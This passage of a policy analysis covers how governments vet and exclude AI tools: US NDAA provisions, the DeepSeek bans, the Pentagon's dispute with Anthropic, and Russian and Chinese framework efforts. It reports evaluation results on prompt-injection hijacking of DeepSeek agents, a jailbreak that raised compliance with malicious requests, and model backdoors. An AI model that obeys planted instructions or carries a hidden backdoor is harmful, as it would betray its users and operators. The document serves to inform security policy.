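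Section 1512 also required a review of the department's current practices, with a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report must cover unauthorised AI software that people in the department use, which an approved-tools list would not reveal. It must also assess models from companies in "foreign countries of concern"; section 1532 of the same act restricts the use of these models.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025) requires the Department of Defense to develop a framework of security requirements for contractors and then make it binding through its purchasing regulations or in a similar way. The framework must cover poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and insider threats. It applies to AI systems that the department acquires and to the components used to develop and run them, including source code, training data and model weights.

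A contractor that builds a classifier with PyTorch would therefore probably have to account for the framework and any pretrained model, even though their makers have no contract with the department. How much the contractor would have to do depends on the risk. Congress wants the strictest protection for the most capable AI systems, similar to that for national security systems. It also wants the department to weigh the benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development, so the contractor might face only light requirements for a small classifier.

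Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. It requires only a progress update to congressional committees within 180 days, also by 16 June 2026. The deadlines have passed, but outsiders may not know what Congress received because neither section requires the department to publish its reports. Changes to the rules for contractors should be easier to track, because changes to purchasing regulations normally go through a public process.

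### Two approaches abroad

France publishes a catalogue of free software that it recommends to public bodies, the *Socle interministériel de logiciels libres*. The catalogue helps officials find programs that other public bodies already use. A French office may also use software that is not in the catalogue, so leaving a product out does not restrict its use as it does at the VA.

Japan's Information System Security Management and Assessment Program (ISMAP) is closer to FedRAMP. Auditors check cloud services against a common set of security requirements, and ministries should in principle choose from the resulting register. A Japanese ministry that downloads PyTorch to its own computers would have to assess it another way, as an American agency would.

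## Why do governments exclude AI tools by maker or country?

The VA and Iron Bank examine products one at a time. With an exclusion list, a government can rule out everything a company makes, including versions that do not exist yet, without testing any of it. The usual argument for doing this has three steps:

1. A hostile state can force a company under its control to tamper with a product or hand over its users' data.
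2. The buyer would probably not notice.
3. The buyer should therefore ask who can give the maker orders, because inspecting the product won't settle the matter.

For China, officials usually support the first step by citing the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The law allows the state to demand this help, but it isn't evidence that the state has demanded it of any AI company. The evidence for the second step is good for large models, since the TrojAI teams found no dependable way to detect a backdoor in them.

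The third step depends on how good the buyer's tests are. Origin is a useful guide while tests are poor, and it would matter less if they improved. Suppose that 1 in 100 models from a hostile state contains a backdoor, against 1 in 1,000 from elsewhere. (Nobody knows the real figures.) If the agriculture ministry's test finds only a fifth of backdoors, a model from the hostile state that passes still has a 0.8% chance of containing one, eight times the risk of an untested model from elsewhere. If the test found 95%, the chance would fall to 0.05%, half the risk of the untested model.

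### A service, a file of weights and a library

The argument is strongest for a hosted service. If the ministry sent farmers' photographs to a model on DeepSeek's own servers, the Chinese state could demand a copy of the data without tampering with anything. The ministry could not see what happened on those servers, and DeepSeek could change the model at any time, perhaps for only one customer. An American service has the same technical weakness, but a different government can give its owner orders.

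How the ministry uses the model matters about as much as who made it. If the ministry downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them on a machine with no internet connection, no photographs leave the building. A state could still have ordered a backdoor before DeepSeek published the file, and the ministry would struggle to find it. But the ministry can record the file's hash to check that it hasn't changed since, and a backdoor in an isolated classifier can only make it give wrong answers. The same weights inside an AI agent that reads email and runs commands could do much more damage.

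For an open-source library, the second step is weakest. The Chinese government could order Baidu, the Chinese company that makes the framework PaddlePaddle, to add harmful code, but anyone can read the source and build the package from it. This offers limited protection, because a framework has millions of lines and a deliberate memory error looks just like an accidental one. Installed packages may also differ from the public source, as LiteLLM's did in October.

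A ban by country would also be hard to apply to a library such as PyTorch, which has backers in both the United States and China.

### Warning lists and bans

In 2018 the Pentagon began to circulate a "do not buy" list of software with Russian or Chinese connections. Silicon UK's *Pentagon Circulates Software ‘Do Not Buy’ List* reports that Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, wanted to reveal software origins that holding companies had obscured. The Pentagon planned to alert contractors through three trade associations, which Lord called an "education process".

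American officials also worried about who had read a program's source code. To sell ArcSight to the Russian government, Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let the FSB, a Russian intelligence agency, examine the security product, which was widely used in US military systems. The FSB might have found flaws it could exploit. The Pentagon had no specific rule against buying software that another government had examined, and a strict rule would have excluded all open-source software, including PyTorch.

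Britain put more weight on inspection. In the same year, its government said it could give "only limited assurance" about the safety of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, because of long-standing weaknesses in Huawei's industrial processes. Such a finding could count against a maker from any country.

Congress had already begun writing bans into the annual defence acts. The act for fiscal 2018, signed in December 2017, barred federal agencies from using products of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), points to section 889 of the fiscal 2019 act, which banned certain telecommunications equipment, particularly Huawei's, and sees the fiscal 2026 act as applying the same method to AI.

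### What section 1532 prohibits

Section 1532 of that act treats two groups of AI products differently. The table follows the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, part of an online archive of AI laws.

| | "Covered artificial intelligence" | AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company" |
|---|---|---|
| Whose products | DeepSeek; High Flyer, the Chinese firm that funds it; and entities that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20% | Companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies under those countries' unmitigated influence, and companies on certain US government lists |
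| What the Secretary of Defense must do | Require their exclusion and removal from the department's systems and devices | Consider issuing guidance to remove those that the Secretary finds a risk to national security |
| What contractors must do | Not use them to perform a defence contract | The same, but only if the Secretary issues the guidance |

The Secretary had 30 days from the act's passage, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal. The act sets no separate deadline for completing it. The contractors' duty began within the same 30 days and applies only to work on defence contracts, so a contractor may still use DeepSeek for other customers.

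The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis needed for national security, for counterterrorism and other military operations, and for mission-critical functions. The exception for testing and analysis allows the department to study the banned models. Each waiver must come with the steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risk.

Several professional summaries merge the two groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a prohibition that includes systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Among law firms, Freshfields includes companies from those countries in the definition of covered AI, and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* also reads the ban as country-wide. Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports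 AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) treats the groups separately, as the Act's text does.

The difference affects defence contractors that use Qwen, the family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Under the broad reading, they had to stop using Qwen on defence work in January 2026, but the text requires this only if the Secretary has issued guidance that covers Qwen. A cautious contractor may drop Qwen anyway, since Freshfields warns that companies may have to certify compliance and could face penalties for a false statement.

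### Does the ban reach derived models and libraries?

Section 1532 doesn't mention models that others derive from DeepSeek's. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. The ban covers AI or "successor artificial intelligence" that is "developed by" DeepSeek, so Perplexity could argue that it developed R1 1776 itself. The Pentagon could reply that most of the work in the model's weights is DeepSeek's. If the ban is meant to keep out backdoors, the Pentagon has the better argument, because a backdoor can survive retraining. The wording would be even harder to apply to a model that was only trained on DeepSeek's written answers.

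The mandatory ban doesn't cover PaddlePaddle, because neither DeepSeek nor High Flyer developed it. Its developer, Baidu, is probably a covered company, so the Secretary could issue guidance against Baidu's AI, but a framework may not count as AI. One definition the act borrows describes a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and PaddlePaddle does none of these until someone builds a model with it. Another definition includes "a set of techniques, including machine learning", which might cover a framework.

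The same question matters more for DeepSeek's own libraries. The company has published FlashMLA and DeepGEMM, which speed up calculations on NVIDIA's chips, and vLLM can use both. If such code counts as AI that DeepSeek developed, a contractor could break the law by serving an American model with vLLM. Congress probably didn't intend this, but the text doesn't rule it out. DITTO, the scanner for pickle files, uses a DeepSeek model by default. The ban more clearly covers that model, so a contractor would need a different model or a waiver to use DITTO on defence work.

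### DeepSeek in other countries

Other governments acted against DeepSeek in 2025, some within weeks of the release of R1 that January, but they gave different reasons.

| Country | Measure | Official reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered a stop to the processing of Italian users' data | DeepSeek gave insufficient answers about its use of personal data and said that European law did not apply to it |
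| Australia, February 2025 | The Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services | An unacceptable security risk, including exposure of data to a foreign government's orders |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | The government barred DeepSeek's products from the state administration after a warning from the national cybersecurity agency | Weak protection of data, possible identification of users, and the legal and political environment in China |

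Italy's measure protected the public's privacy and would have made sense against any company that gave the same answers, whatever its country. Australia's minister also called the government's approach "country-agnostic", although the official reasoning included exposure to orders from a foreign government. Of the three, the Czech agency relied most openly on the Chinese state's power over the company.

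The Czech warning exempted DeepSeek's open models if their code was available for inspection and users ran them locally, without contact with the company's servers. Most of the reasons in the table concern data that users send to DeepSeek, so they don't apply when the model runs offline. Section 1532 has no such exemption, so a military laboratory needs a waiver even for weights on an isolated computer.

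### What American testers found

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated R1 from May, and V3.1. It compared them with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results don't cover how DeepSeek handles data.

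- **Hijacking.** Agents built on the updated R1, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.
- **Harmful requests.** With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
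- **Propaganda.** The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- **Cost.** One American model achieved similar performance for 35% less on average.

The first result matters most to the ministry if it builds an agent. A farmer, or someone posing as one, could hide instructions in an uploaded document. An agent based on R1 would be more likely to obey them, which is dangerous whether or not DeepSeek intended the weakness.

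Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes open models with few safeguards, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI's evaluation had presented ordinary weaknesses as a national threat without finding a backdoor, spyware or any theft of data. This is a fair criticism of the publicity, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but a weaker one of the measurements. CAISI's tests also could not have ruled out a hidden backdoor in DeepSeek.

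The results also don't show that Chinese origin caused the weaknesses. DeepSeek may have put less effort into safety training than its American rivals, in which case a careless American company could produce an equally vulnerable model. An agency could use CAISI's method to measure hijacking and reject any model that exceeded a set limit. It would have to repeat the tests, because the models in the evaluation are more than a year old and DeepSeek has released newer ones.

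### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company that had passed several of the government's own checks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received a high-level FedRAMP authorisation in June 2025. A month later the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

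The dispute began that autumn, when the department (which the administration calls the Department of War) asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance when they wrote existing law, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

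On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead declare it essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

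The formal designation followed on 3 March and rested on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
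| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

The Pentagon's case came mainly from a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Claude a black box in the hands of a "hostile party" that could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion, cites press reports that the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the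 designation that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or switch off a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before use. In California, the government did not dispute this and instead argued that the danger was that Anthropic might poison a future version.

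Judge Rita Lin found no basis for that fear. She read section 3252 as covering covert attacks, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, which left only its distrust of Anthropic. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for public criticism. The Pentagon's conduct also weakened its case. The day after the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and by April the government was discussing how to use Mythos, the company's newer model. The risk assessment had also come from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the department's rules assign such assessments to its intelligence under secretary.

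The appeals court read the broader 2018 law differently. The majority held that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA, *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). It gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, close to "control", so bad intent wasn't required. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use the old version forever. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses the department considered authorised (Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

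Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was meant for deceptive, intentionally subversive acts, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026) listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) expected the government to appeal the California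 ruling.

The argument from origin fits this case badly, because the Pentagon did not claim that a foreign state could give Anthropic orders. Without that claim, the difficulty of inspecting a model gives no reason to single out one maker. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, but the models that would replace Claude are black boxes too.

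The Pentagon's better argument is that a supplier that forbids certain uses may train its next model to refuse them, so a military that depends on the model could lose a function it needs. The department can avoid this in its own systems by buying from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do. The risk is harder to address in contractors' products, which may include Claude. The appeals court accepted a "clean break" as an alternative to examining every contractor's use of Claude, while Lin found no sign that the department had considered anything less drastic.

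### Security, trade and politics

Critics of exclusion say that a government can use security as a pretext to protect its own companies or punish its opponents. China and Russia called earlier American restrictions on Huawei, ZTE and Kaspersky protectionist. Both governments have an interest in saying so, but the charge became easier to believe when Lutnick presented the CAISI results as a victory for American AI.

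The California ruling gives stronger evidence of political misuse, since a judge examined the government's records and found retaliation. The appeals court disagreed about the motive and attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term. Even on that view, the Pentagon used a security power to respond to a commercial disagreement. CCIA, which represents technology companies, fears the power could be used to coerce suppliers. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the appeals court's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

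Defenders of exclusion can reply that a risk can be real even if the motives for a ban are mixed. If officials type secrets into a service in China, the danger is the same whether or not an American company profits from the ban. A government also can't wait for proof of tampering, because by then it may have lost the secrets. And it has no duty to buy from anyone, so wrongly rejecting a safe product usually just leaves it with a somewhat worse or more expensive tool.

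That last point is weaker when there are no good substitutes or when a ban extends beyond the government's own systems to contractors. Anthropic told the California court that reinstating all the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Comparing a government's restrictions with the risks is one way to judge its motives. The Czech exemption for local models fits the risk, because the worry about data does not apply to them. Section 1532 fits less closely. It bans DeepSeek's weights even on an isolated computer, but allows a contractor to send defence work to another Chinese company's servers unless the Secretary uses the power Congress gave to extend the ban. Other rules may forbid that, but the section as written looks more like a response to the best-known Chinese AI company than a ranking of dangers.

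Procedural rules can also limit misuse. Section 3252 requires the Secretary to explain in writing why no milder measure would work, and to tell Congress which milder measures the department considered. Foreign companies can sometimes benefit from such rules too. Judge Lin cites a 2026 case in which the D.C. Circuit found procedural errors in the Pentagon's designation of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors. The court sent the decision back to the department but left the designation in place in the meantime.

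## Why do some states make their own versions of the frameworks?

Congress wrote its bans on Chinese AI to keep foreign products out of government systems, whereas a country under foreign sanctions worries about losing software it already uses. That could happen even with a flawless framework, because the risk depends on who can cut off the supply.

### GitHub and MATLAB

In July 2019 GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Developers there lost their private repositories and paid services, though they could still read and copy public code. Iranian users got the full service back in January 2021, after GitHub obtained a US government licence. In April 2022 GitHub suspended accounts linked to Russian companies under sanctions, including one belonging to an AI laboratory at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

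A team that loses its GitHub account usually keeps its code, because each developer has a copy, but it may lose the record of known bugs and the automated process that builds its releases.

Two universities in the Chinese city of Harbin lost more in June 2020, when the American company MathWorks ended their use of MATLAB, a widely used engineering program for calculations and simulations. The US Commerce Department had put Harbin Institute of Technology and Harbin Engineering University on a list of organisations to which American companies may not export without a licence. Some of the work could move to GNU Octave, the free program that the VA's contractor was vetting, but Octave has no full replacement for MATLAB's simulation tools.

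Nobody can withdraw PyTorch in this way. Its licence lets anyone use, change and share the code, and downloaded copies keep working. But a country that relies on PyTorch still needs new versions from abroad, because people keep finding flaws in old ones. It also needs access to the foreign sites that distribute them, and foreign maintainers who will accept its repairs. In October 2024 the leaders of the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, citing legal compliance.

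Chip support is the hardest part to replace. PyTorch depends on NVIDIA's closed packages to run on NVIDIA's graphics chips, so a country could maintain its own copy of PyTorch for years and still be unable to run it on a new chip.

### How ISP RAS checked the frameworks

Russia's main effort is at the Institute for System Programming (ISP RAS), which Avetisyan directs. In 2021 it opened a research centre for trusted AI with support from the Ministry of Economic Development. One of the centre's tasks was to make trusted versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch. Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues (2022) described the work in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* ("Trusted Artificial Intelligence").

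The researchers first asked where an attacker could get data into the frameworks. They chose the code that loads models, because people often take trained models from sources they have no reason to trust. Later flaws in weights-only loading showed that this was a good choice.

They then tested the code with a fuzzer called Sydr. A simple check can stop an ordinary fuzzer. For example, if the loader rejects any file that does not start with a particular four-byte value, random bytes would pass about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Sydr adds symbolic execution, which turns the check into an equation and solves it to find the right four bytes. The fuzzer can then test the code behind the check.

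Another tool, Svace, reads the source code without running it. It might notice, for example, that a function takes a length from a file and uses it without checking it. Together the two tools found 29 errors:

| Method | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with Sydr | 7 | 1 |
| Reading the source with Svace | 13 | 8 |

This is a modest number for frameworks with millions of lines of code. The fuzzer IvySyn found 61 vulnerabilities in them at about the same time, but the counts are not strictly comparable because many errors are not vulnerabilities and the two tools examined different code.

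ISP RAS reported the errors to the frameworks' developers and proposed repairs for some of them. According to its *Catalogue of Technologies* (2022), the developers had accepted ten patches and were reviewing ten more. In a later article, Avetisyan reported about 300 accepted fixes, but those were for Linux and related system software. The researchers also repaired TensorFlow's tests in OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects. This repair may have done more good than any single patch, because the tests can keep finding errors in new code.

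The institute collected all its repairs in its own copies of PyTorch 1.11.0 and TensorFlow 2.8.2. In late 2022 it still called these copies prototypes, and its industrial partners, including the antivirus company Kaspersky, were trying them out.

By May 2025 the plan had grown to cover other open-source tools. Padaryan (2025), who leads a working group on secure AI development, wrote in *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* ("Secure Development of AI Technologies") that trusted versions would gradually replace these, as they had with PyTorch and TensorFlow. Much of this work remained. His slides recommend Microsoft's Presidio for finding confidential data and ModelScan for checking models, and list many tasks for which ISP RAS was still developing its own tool.

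Avetisyan says the aim is independence as well as security. He argues that even very good technology would not be enough to achieve independence, because Russian companies also have to stop competing over basic software and maintain a shared repository of trusted code. He mainly means independence from the West. In 2022 ISP RAS ran joint laboratories with Huawei and with the South Korean company Samsung.

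### What "trusted" means in Russia

Russian documents use "trusted" in several senses. In slides from January 2025, Avetisyan explained that in his field it means security. The national standard for AI terms, GOST R 71476-2024, follows an international standard and defines the concept more broadly. Rakhmetov (2026), in *AI Cybersecurity. P. 3*, summarises its definition of trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that can be verified. By that definition, a classifier that is secure but mislabels half of all leaves would not be trustworthy.

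In Russian procurement, "trusted" is also a legal status. Maximenko and Polevaya (2026), of the law firm KKMP, set out the conditions in *Требования к программному обеспечению и моделям искусственного интеллекта* ("Requirements for Software and Artificial Intelligence Models"). To join the official list of trusted software, a product must already be in a Russian software register and must pass an examination at an accredited testing centre. Several other conditions have more to do with dependence than with flaws:

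- only the owner or other Russian contractors may develop the product
- its owner must be able to build and test it in Russia, in an isolated environment
- updates must come from servers in Russia, with no connection to foreign ones
- the owner may not pay foreigners for rights or development work

The owner must also fix a vulnerability within 30 days of its publication in the Russian government's database. Iron Bank allows 15 days for critical flaws and 35 for serious ones, so the Russian deadline is not unusually strict. The deadline could be looser in practice if a flaw reaches the Russian database later than the international ones.

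A framework could meet these conditions and still contain many undiscovered errors. ISP RAS's version of PyTorch does not gain the legal status just because the institute calls it trusted.

### Threat lists and registers

Russia's Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) sets the rules for protecting information in government systems. In December 2025 it added AI to its database of security threats for the first time. www1.ru (2025) reports that the entries cover models, training data and the small add-on files that adapt a language model to a new task. The threats listed include attacks through flaws in AI frameworks, altered instructions to a model or agent, and floods of requests that use up a customer's quota.

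Organisations legally required to protect their systems must consult this database when deciding which attacks to prepare for. Companies that write software for the government or for critical infrastructure must also take it into account. The database lists the danger but does not specify which version of PyTorch is safe.

FSTEC's Order 117 has applied to AI in government since 1 March 2026. It covers the information systems of state bodies, state-owned unitary enterprises and state institutions, according to ibtrans.ru's *As of March 1, 2026, the Requirements for protecting information* (2026). *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* ("A Method for Testing the Security of AI Systems"; Basharin, 2026) describes the order's two paragraphs about AI. One requires protection for data, models and their parameters, and the other requires statistical criteria for spotting unreliable answers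 and a response when they occur. The requirement on unreliable answers is unusual in security rules, and it could catch some library errors that no vulnerability scanner would find.

In April FSTEC followed the order with detailed guidance, *The Composition and Content of Measures and Measures to Protect Information* (2026), which applies to operators of critical infrastructure, among others. Basharin's working group has turned the rules into 117 test requirements. In his slides, Basharin suggests free tools for supply-chain checks, including Trivy, the scanner that attackers used to reach LiteLLM in March 2026.

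The rules for software in general are stricter in critical infrastructure. Maximenko and Polevaya report that, since March 2026, operators may use only programs from one of two official registers of Russian software. At the most important facilities, trusted software gets the highest priority in purchasing, and the larger state-linked buyers need permission to buy foreign programs. It is less clear how these rules apply to a free framework inside a Russian product. A power company that buys a registered fault detector built with PyTorch seems to comply, even though most of the code came from abroad.

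A separate register of trusted AI has made less progress. A work plan, *Реестр доверенных технологий ИИ* ("Register of Trusted AI Technologies"), scheduled a concept for April 2025 and a design for December 2025. In March 2026 the government published a draft law that would have allowed state systems to use only AI models from such a register. But parliament passed a much narrower law in July, and Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) notes that this law no longer contained the provisions on trusted models.

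| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires for AI |
|---|---|---|
| FSTEC threat database, AI entries since December 2025 | organisations with a legal duty to protect their systems | consider the listed attacks |
| FSTEC Order 117, since 1 March 2026 | state bodies, unitary enterprises and institutions | protect data and models, and deal with unreliable answers |
| Law 325-FZ, since 1 March 2026 | operators of critical infrastructure | use software from Russian registers |
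| Law 243-FZ, in stages from 1 September 2026 | developers, owners and users of large models | use only approved domestic models wherever the government orders it, from March 2027 at the earliest |

Banks have received only advice so far. Bank of Russia's *AI security in finance* (2026) announced recommendations in June. They suggest that each bank develop its own way of judging open-source AI components, using evidence such as a software inventory, a programme of rewards for people who find flaws, and regular audits. Using ISP RAS's frameworks is not among the recommendations.

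### Sovereign and national models

The July law, 243-FZ, covers models with at least a billion parameters, so it would not apply to a small leaf classifier or to PyTorch itself. It creates two categories of Russian model. For a "sovereign" model, a Russian company must carry out every stage of development. A "national" model may contain foreign components if they have an open-source licence, but a Russian company must decide its essential characteristics. Both must process and store data in Russia. The state must also confirm that they comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a condition unrelated to security or supply.

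From 1 March 2027 the government may name uses for which only these models are allowed. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of a sensitive area where this could apply. Kapranov (2026) reported in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that officials wanted to start with important critical infrastructure. The law does not ban foreign models elsewhere (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026).

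Russia's AI law also has a long transition period. According to sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), a model already in use on 1 March 2027 may stay in use until September 2032, even in a restricted sector, if its data remain in Russia. An agency that wants to keep a downloaded foreign model therefore has a reason to install it before March 2027.

The national category seems to allow a model trained with PyTorch, because PyTorch has an open-source licence. The sovereign category is harder to meet, and Thotahewage and Tarasenko read it as requiring components made entirely by a Russian developer. If that includes the framework, ISP RAS's version of PyTorch would not qualify, since foreigners wrote nearly all of it.

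The developer of a sovereign model must also make the whole development process reproducible, including training. Officials will have to decide what counts as a reproduction, because repeating the same training run normally produces different weights.

Perhaps few models qualify for Russia's national category. *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) argues that almost all of the country's major AI systems are based on foreign models. If so, the category lets Russia keep using foreign work while limiting who controls the resulting systems.

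### China's separate frameworks

Chinese companies have written their own frameworks. Baidu released PaddlePaddle as open source in 2016, before the worst of the trade conflict with the United States, so fear of sanctions probably wasn't the original reason. The link to sanctions is clearer for Huawei, which released MindSpore in March 2020, ten months after the Commerce Department restricted American exports to it. Huawei designed MindSpore to work closely with its own Ascend chips, which don't need NVIDIA's closed packages. MindSpore therefore addresses a dependence on NVIDIA that would remain even with a checked copy of PyTorch.

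The Chinese government has encouraged this work. Its 2021 five-year plan called for self-reliance in technology and listed deep-learning frameworks among its AI priorities. In 2020 the industry ministry chose Gitee, a Chinese site similar to GitHub, to develop a national platform for open-source code, and Huawei published MindSpore on Gitee.

Using a domestic code host avoids the risk of American sanctions, but the country's own government can still restrict access. In May 2022 the Chinese code host Gitee closed public access to its repositories until staff had reviewed them, and developers suspected official censorship. Chinese programmers whose projects disappeared that week were no better off than Iranian programmers affected by American sanctions in 2019.

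It is hard to tell how widely people use the Chinese frameworks. Baidu counts more than 20 million developers in the combined community for PaddlePaddle and its Ernie language models, but that figure doesn't show how many of them build models with PaddlePaddle. The best-known Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, are published in forms that run on PyTorch, which suggests that the Chinese frameworks play a smaller role than Baidu's figure implies. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and maintains a plug-in that runs PyTorch on Ascend chips, so it seems to keep its own framework, MindSpore, as much for insurance against losing access to PyTorch as to replace it.

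Government purchasing does not obviously favour either MindSpore or PyTorch. In December 2023 China published its first lists of processors, operating systems and databases that had passed a state security assessment, and told public bodies to buy from them. The lists did not include AI frameworks. A rule favouring Chinese chips would help MindSpore indirectly, but less than it once would have, because PyTorch now runs on those chips too.

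### Is a separate version safer?

ISP RAS's work has helped people outside Russia. Anyone who installed a later version of PyTorch or TensorFlow, including American agencies that would never buy Russian software, got the fixes that the developers accepted. Sharing the fixes also saves the institute work, because it would have to add any fix it kept private to every new version and adjust it whenever the surrounding code changed.

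The developers do have to check carefully what they accept. Avetisyan himself warns that ordinary errors are very hard to tell from deliberate backdoors. This gives Russia a reason to inspect foreign code, and gives others an equally good reason to inspect patches from a Russian state institute or anyone else.

The main danger of a separate version is falling behind the original. TensorFlow 2.8.2 contained the CONV_3D_TRANSPOSE flaw, so users of the Russian copy were safe only if ISP RAS had found and fixed the flaw itself or applied Google's fix. The 2.8 series had no official fix for CVE-2022-41887. PyTorch 1.11.0 was released before weights-only loading, the most important protection against malicious model files, so a copy based on it would have lacked that protection unless the institute added it.

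ISP RAS knew about this problem and built a system for checking new changes and keeping its copies up to date. PyTorch has roughly 17,000 changes a year. If an engineer could check 20 a day, spending about 20 minutes on each, for 220 working days a year, checking them all would take four full-time engineers. Automated tools reduce the work, but someone still has to judge their warnings.

A short delay can also be useful, since a copy that runs a few weeks behind the original gets the benefit of a waiting period. Extending the delay to a year adds almost no benefit and leaves the copy with a year of published flaws that attackers can look up.

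Completely separate frameworks inherit fewer known flaws, but fewer people look for new ones. Thousands of outsiders read, test and break PyTorch every day. A flaw in MindSpore may last longer because fewer people run into it.

Most countries that fear losing access could take a cheaper precaution than building a new framework. The ministry with the leaf classifier could keep its own copies of PyTorch's source code, every package it depends on and the pretrained model, and practise rebuilding the system offline. It could then keep the system running if it lost access to GitHub or PyPI, and would still receive fixes until that happened. A hardened repository could provide the same protection for a whole government. Neither measure would help if a new NVIDIA chip came without software, a problem that only a country with its own chips could solve.

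## Do approved-tool lists make government AI safer?

A government that keeps its own copies of PyTorch and other components has to decide which copies to keep and who will check them. In 2021 Lohn argued for choosing and checking them centrally, because components change constantly and security engineers have time to examine only the most important ones. Lohn wanted the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies to list the datasets, models and libraries that their critical systems use most, and wanted the government to offer known-good copies of them.

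Reviewing packages centrally could save a lot of work. Suppose 300 government teams each use a basic PyTorch installation of about 20 Python packages. If every team reviews its own copy, they do 6,000 reviews, mostly of the same files. A central office would need to do only 20 and could spend far longer on each.

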